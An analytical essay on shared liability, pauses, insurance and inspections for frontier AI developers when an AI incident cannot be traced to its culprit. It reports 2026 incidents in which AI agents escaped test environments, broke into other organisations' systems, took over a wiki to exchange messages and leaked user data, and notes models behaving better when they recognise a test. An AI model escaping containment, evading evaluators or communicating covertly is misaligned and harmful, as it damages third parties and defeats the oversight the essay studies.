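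Shared penalties would do little to deter the culprit directly. Suppose five developers are worth $20 billion each and one of them causes a $100 billion disaster. The culprit loses $20 billion with or without the scheme, but each rival's loss rises from nothing to $20 billion. If a rival could cut the culprit's annual risk of disaster from 1% to 0.5% by monitoring it, that would be worth $100 million a year to the rival, nearly as much as INPO's whole budget. With stakes this high, monitoring is easily worth its cost, provided that the rival can find out anything useful.

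Friedman would charge each developer according to its riskiness, using figures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue. These mostly measure how big a developer is, so a company that made its models safer without shrinking would owe the same share, as with market-share liability for drugs. A formula that charged careful developers less would need evidence from inspectors.

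His scheme also requires a court to find somebody liable first. A legislature could extend it by treating an unidentified culprit like a bankrupt one and charging the whole pool. But as with the surgical team, splitting the penalty would reward the culprit for staying hidden, and charging every developer the full amount would take far more from the innocent.

An insurer could do some of the monitoring. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) recommends a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, to cover a few major developers for catastrophic risks. It could inspect its members, raise the premiums of careless ones and refuse to cover the worst. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks such an insurer is unlikely to form unless governments require developers to buy the right kind of cover. This is an attractive form of self-policing because careless developers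 pay more before anything has gone wrong, but it requires developers to give the insurer access.

A pool also needs a definition of the event that triggers it. A reactor meltdown is easy to recognise, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that insurers and developers may disagree about what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover each kind deserves. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposed including events that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe. That would give developers a reason both to prevent near misses and to keep quiet about them.

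The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has drafted state laws that would not make developers pay for harm caused by their rivals. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill, would allow joint liability among the companies in an AI product's supply chain. Another of the group's proposals would make developers liable without proof of carelessness. The group argues in a summary of the bill that victims "can't prove what they can't see" inside a laboratory (Future of Life Institute, 2026). That would help victims who know whose model did the damage, which the hospitals do not.

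### What rivals can see and do

Developers learn a good deal about one another from the people they hire. Researchers move between the leading companies and know how their old employer tested its models and where it cut corners. But their knowledge soon goes out of date because they can't see what the models do after they leave, and trade-secret law and confidentiality agreements limit what they can share.

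Companies can also test a rival's products. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other's released models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. Such tests would not have exposed the escapes of 2026, because the models that broke out of their test environments were unreleased, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. A rival would have needed access to the other company's internal systems to detect those escapes. Even that access might not have been enough, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, a problem that evaluators described to Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

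Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have already agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. A technical report by the forum also calls for consistent testing protocols across models. After an untraced incident, common tests could show which developers had a model capable of causing it. This would narrow the group of suspects and let some developers clear themselves, but it would not show which of the remaining models caused the incident.

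Mutual inspections like INPO's would reveal more, but trade secrets make them harder to arrange among AI developers. INPO's visiting experts come from other operators, many of which sell electricity in different places. An engineer who learns a better way to maintain a pump does not take away anyone's customers. An AI researcher who reads a rival's training records might learn the methods that give the rival its lead. INPO forbids members to use its information for competitive advantage, but AI developers would find it hard to stop a researcher from using what they remember. Independent inspectors would pose less risk to trade secrets, though fewer of them would have recent experience of building the largest models.

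Besides watching a rival, some developers could refuse to supply it with computing power if they thought it was taking dangerous risks. Google, for example, builds its own models and also supplies computing power to Anthropic. But a supplier could also use safety as an excuse to cripple a competitor.

Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from policing one another. A company may usually choose its own customers, but rivals who agree to cut off another company, or to produce less, risk breaking American antitrust law. King and Lenox note that these rules often stop trade associations from imposing explicit penalties on their members. Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would probably be lawful, but he would write an exemption into the statute to remove any doubt.

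Any antitrust exemption for AI developers should be narrow. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting it. AI developers with permission to agree on safety standards could similarly agree on weak ones. The law could let them exchange incident reports and pay for inspections, but let only the government order a pause or cut off a developer's computing power.

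### Why a shared pause can leave the culprit ahead

A pause works differently from a fine because a race depends on relative position. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Suppose this becomes law, and one of two equally advanced developers secretly skips a 90-day wait, gaining a three-month lead. An incident follows, and nobody can tell whose model caused it.

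If the government makes both developers pause for six months, the culprit is still three months ahead when they start again. The table shows the alternatives.

| Who pauses for six months | The culprit's position afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Three months ahead |
| Both developers | Three months ahead |
| The culprit alone | Three months behind |
| The innocent developer alone | Nine months ahead |

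Pausing one developer at random is no better. The culprit is equally likely to finish three months behind or nine months ahead, so its average lead is three months, the same as if both had paused. If an investigation always blames one of the two, it must identify the right one more than 75% of the time for the culprit to fall behind on average.

Taking the same share of computing power from everyone has much the same effect, because the innocent developer needs that power to catch up. A shared fine does hurt the culprit, since he loses money whatever his rivals pay. But a rich developer may not mind paying if the same fine ruins a poorer rival.

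A pause also costs the culprit money, because it delays revenue. Suppose that each month of lead is worth $2 billion and each month of pause costs a developer $500 million. Skipping the wait gains the culprit three months of lead, worth $6 billion, while a six-month pause for everyone costs it $3 billion. Even if an incident were certain to follow, the pause would have to last more than a year to make skipping the wait unprofitable. If the chance of an incident were one in ten, the pause would have to last more than ten years.

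Pausing only the culprit costs it far more than a shared pause, because it also falls six months behind its competitors. The total is $15 billion, but with a one-in-ten chance of an incident, the expected cost is only $1.5 billion. If incidents are rare, a penalty imposed only after one is too weak even when the government can identify the culprit. The government would do better to check whether developers skip the wait. An inspector with an even chance of catching a skipped wait would raise the expected cost to $7.5 billion, more than the $6 billion gain from skipping it.

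The innocent developer already has a reason to expose a rival that cheats. If it can prove what the rival did and get only the rival paused, it goes from three months behind to three months ahead. The threat of a shared pause strengthens this motive but gives the developer no new evidence. The developer has the same motive to falsely accuse an honest rival.

A pause that preserves every developer's relative position is much more useful as a precaution than as a punishment. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that when a developer's model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, that developer should stop certain work, other developers should stop related work, and all of them should resume once they have adequate safeguards. A developer that finds a danger in its own model can then report it without falling behind. LawAI notes that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for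 slower development in 2026. A common pause would let them slow down together, but it can reassure them only if a developer that secretly keeps working faces a penalty of its own.

### Culprits outside the group

A shared pause also helps developers it doesn't cover. If a foreign developer is three months behind the Americans, a six-month American pause puts it three months ahead. In theory, the prospect of losing their lead gives American developers more reason to restrain one another. But a government worried about foreign competition may not impose the pause, and developers that expect it to back down have little reason to spend money on inspections.

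The foreign developer might also be the culprit. An American court may be unable to make it pay. American chip controls already restrict Chinese companies whether or not they have caused an incident, so the United States has less left to threaten them with after one.

Open-weight models make the suspect group even larger, because anyone can remove a model's safeguards and use it anonymously. The original developer can't see the changes or take the model back. Adding the developer to the group would make it responsible, like the host of Becker's cocktail party, for people it can't control. It might respond by not releasing its next model, which could be good or bad but wouldn't deter anyone who already had a copy of the last one.

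If outsiders cause most of the untraced incidents, the group's members gain little by policing themselves. Suppose outsiders have a 20% chance of causing one in a given year, and the members together have a 5% chance. The members then face a 24% chance of a penalty, and policing themselves perfectly would reduce that chance only to 20%. They would gain more from tools for tracing attacks, which could prove that the culprit was somebody else.

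### Whether developers would report their own accidents

Developers sometimes identify themselves as the culprit. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to LawAI, 700 agents were involved. OpenAI later admitted that its agents had also taken over a German wiki to exchange messages, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and entered a private Australian government health portal. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

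OpenAI and Anthropic may now be fined over incidents they disclosed. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had asked both companies for information and was assessing their replies. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Act exempts research, however, and lawyers disagree about whether it applies to these incidents, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

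The Commission sent its questions because it thought the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It may therefore be seeking a fuller account, not simply punishing the companies for giving one. But a company that disclosed nothing would have avoided these questions unless somebody else discovered the break-in, so other developers may conclude that it is safer to say nothing.

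A penalty on all developers could make silence less attractive. Suppose an agent escapes and breaks into another company. There is a 50% chance that anyone outside notices, and then a 20% chance that investigators trace it to the right developer. The penalty for a known culprit is 100. If an untraced culprit faces no penalty, the developer's expected penalty for staying silent is 10. If every suspect is penalized 100 whenever investigators fail to trace a discovered incident, it rises to 50. The penalty for confessing is 100 in either case, so the developer still stays silent. But with the shared penalty, the government could get a confession by lowering the penalty for confessing to just under 50, rather than just under 10.

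The benefit depends on outsiders noticing the break-in. If the chance of that is only 5%, the expected penalty for silence is just 5 even under a shared penalty, and the developer will own up only if doing so would do it almost no harm. Shared penalties are therefore least effective at getting developers to report the accidents that a government would most like to hear about, such as an escape that did no visible damage.

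The rules would also have to spare everyone else the penalty once the culprit confessed. If the whole industry had to pause after any serious incident, whoever caused it, a confession would hurt every rival. Developers who heard about an accident through a new employee or the Frontier Model Forum would share the culprit's interest in hiding it. Under such a rule, the disclosures of 2026 could have halted work at companies that had nothing to do with them, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have had another reason to disclose as little as possible.

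INPO separates learning from punishment more carefully. Its members promptly report equipment failures and near misses to one another, and it keeps its evaluations of each plant confidential. But if it discovers that an operator has broken federal rules, it makes sure the NRC finds out. An AI equivalent could let developers share near misses privately while requiring them to tell the government about any agent that got into someone else's computers. With this confidentiality, however, the public and the victims may learn less than they did from the companies' disclosures in 2026.

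Amodei's November plan relies less on confessions. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training, but he opposes a general pause. In the example, suppose on-site evaluators would catch 90% of escapes and know whose model it was. A developer that stayed silent would then face an expected penalty of 90 even with no threat to its rivals, so a small discount would be enough to make confessing the better choice. Before any accident happened, evaluators could also catch a developer that skipped the 90-day wait.

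The 90% figure is optimistic if evaluators see only what a company chooses to show them. Axios reports that safety testing has depended on companies volunteering to work with outside evaluators, so the law would have to guarantee access to internal logs and unreleased models. Evaluators would also need protection from dismissal by the company they were monitoring. Neither evaluators nor a penalty on the five largest developers would cover someone who modifies an open-weight model at home.
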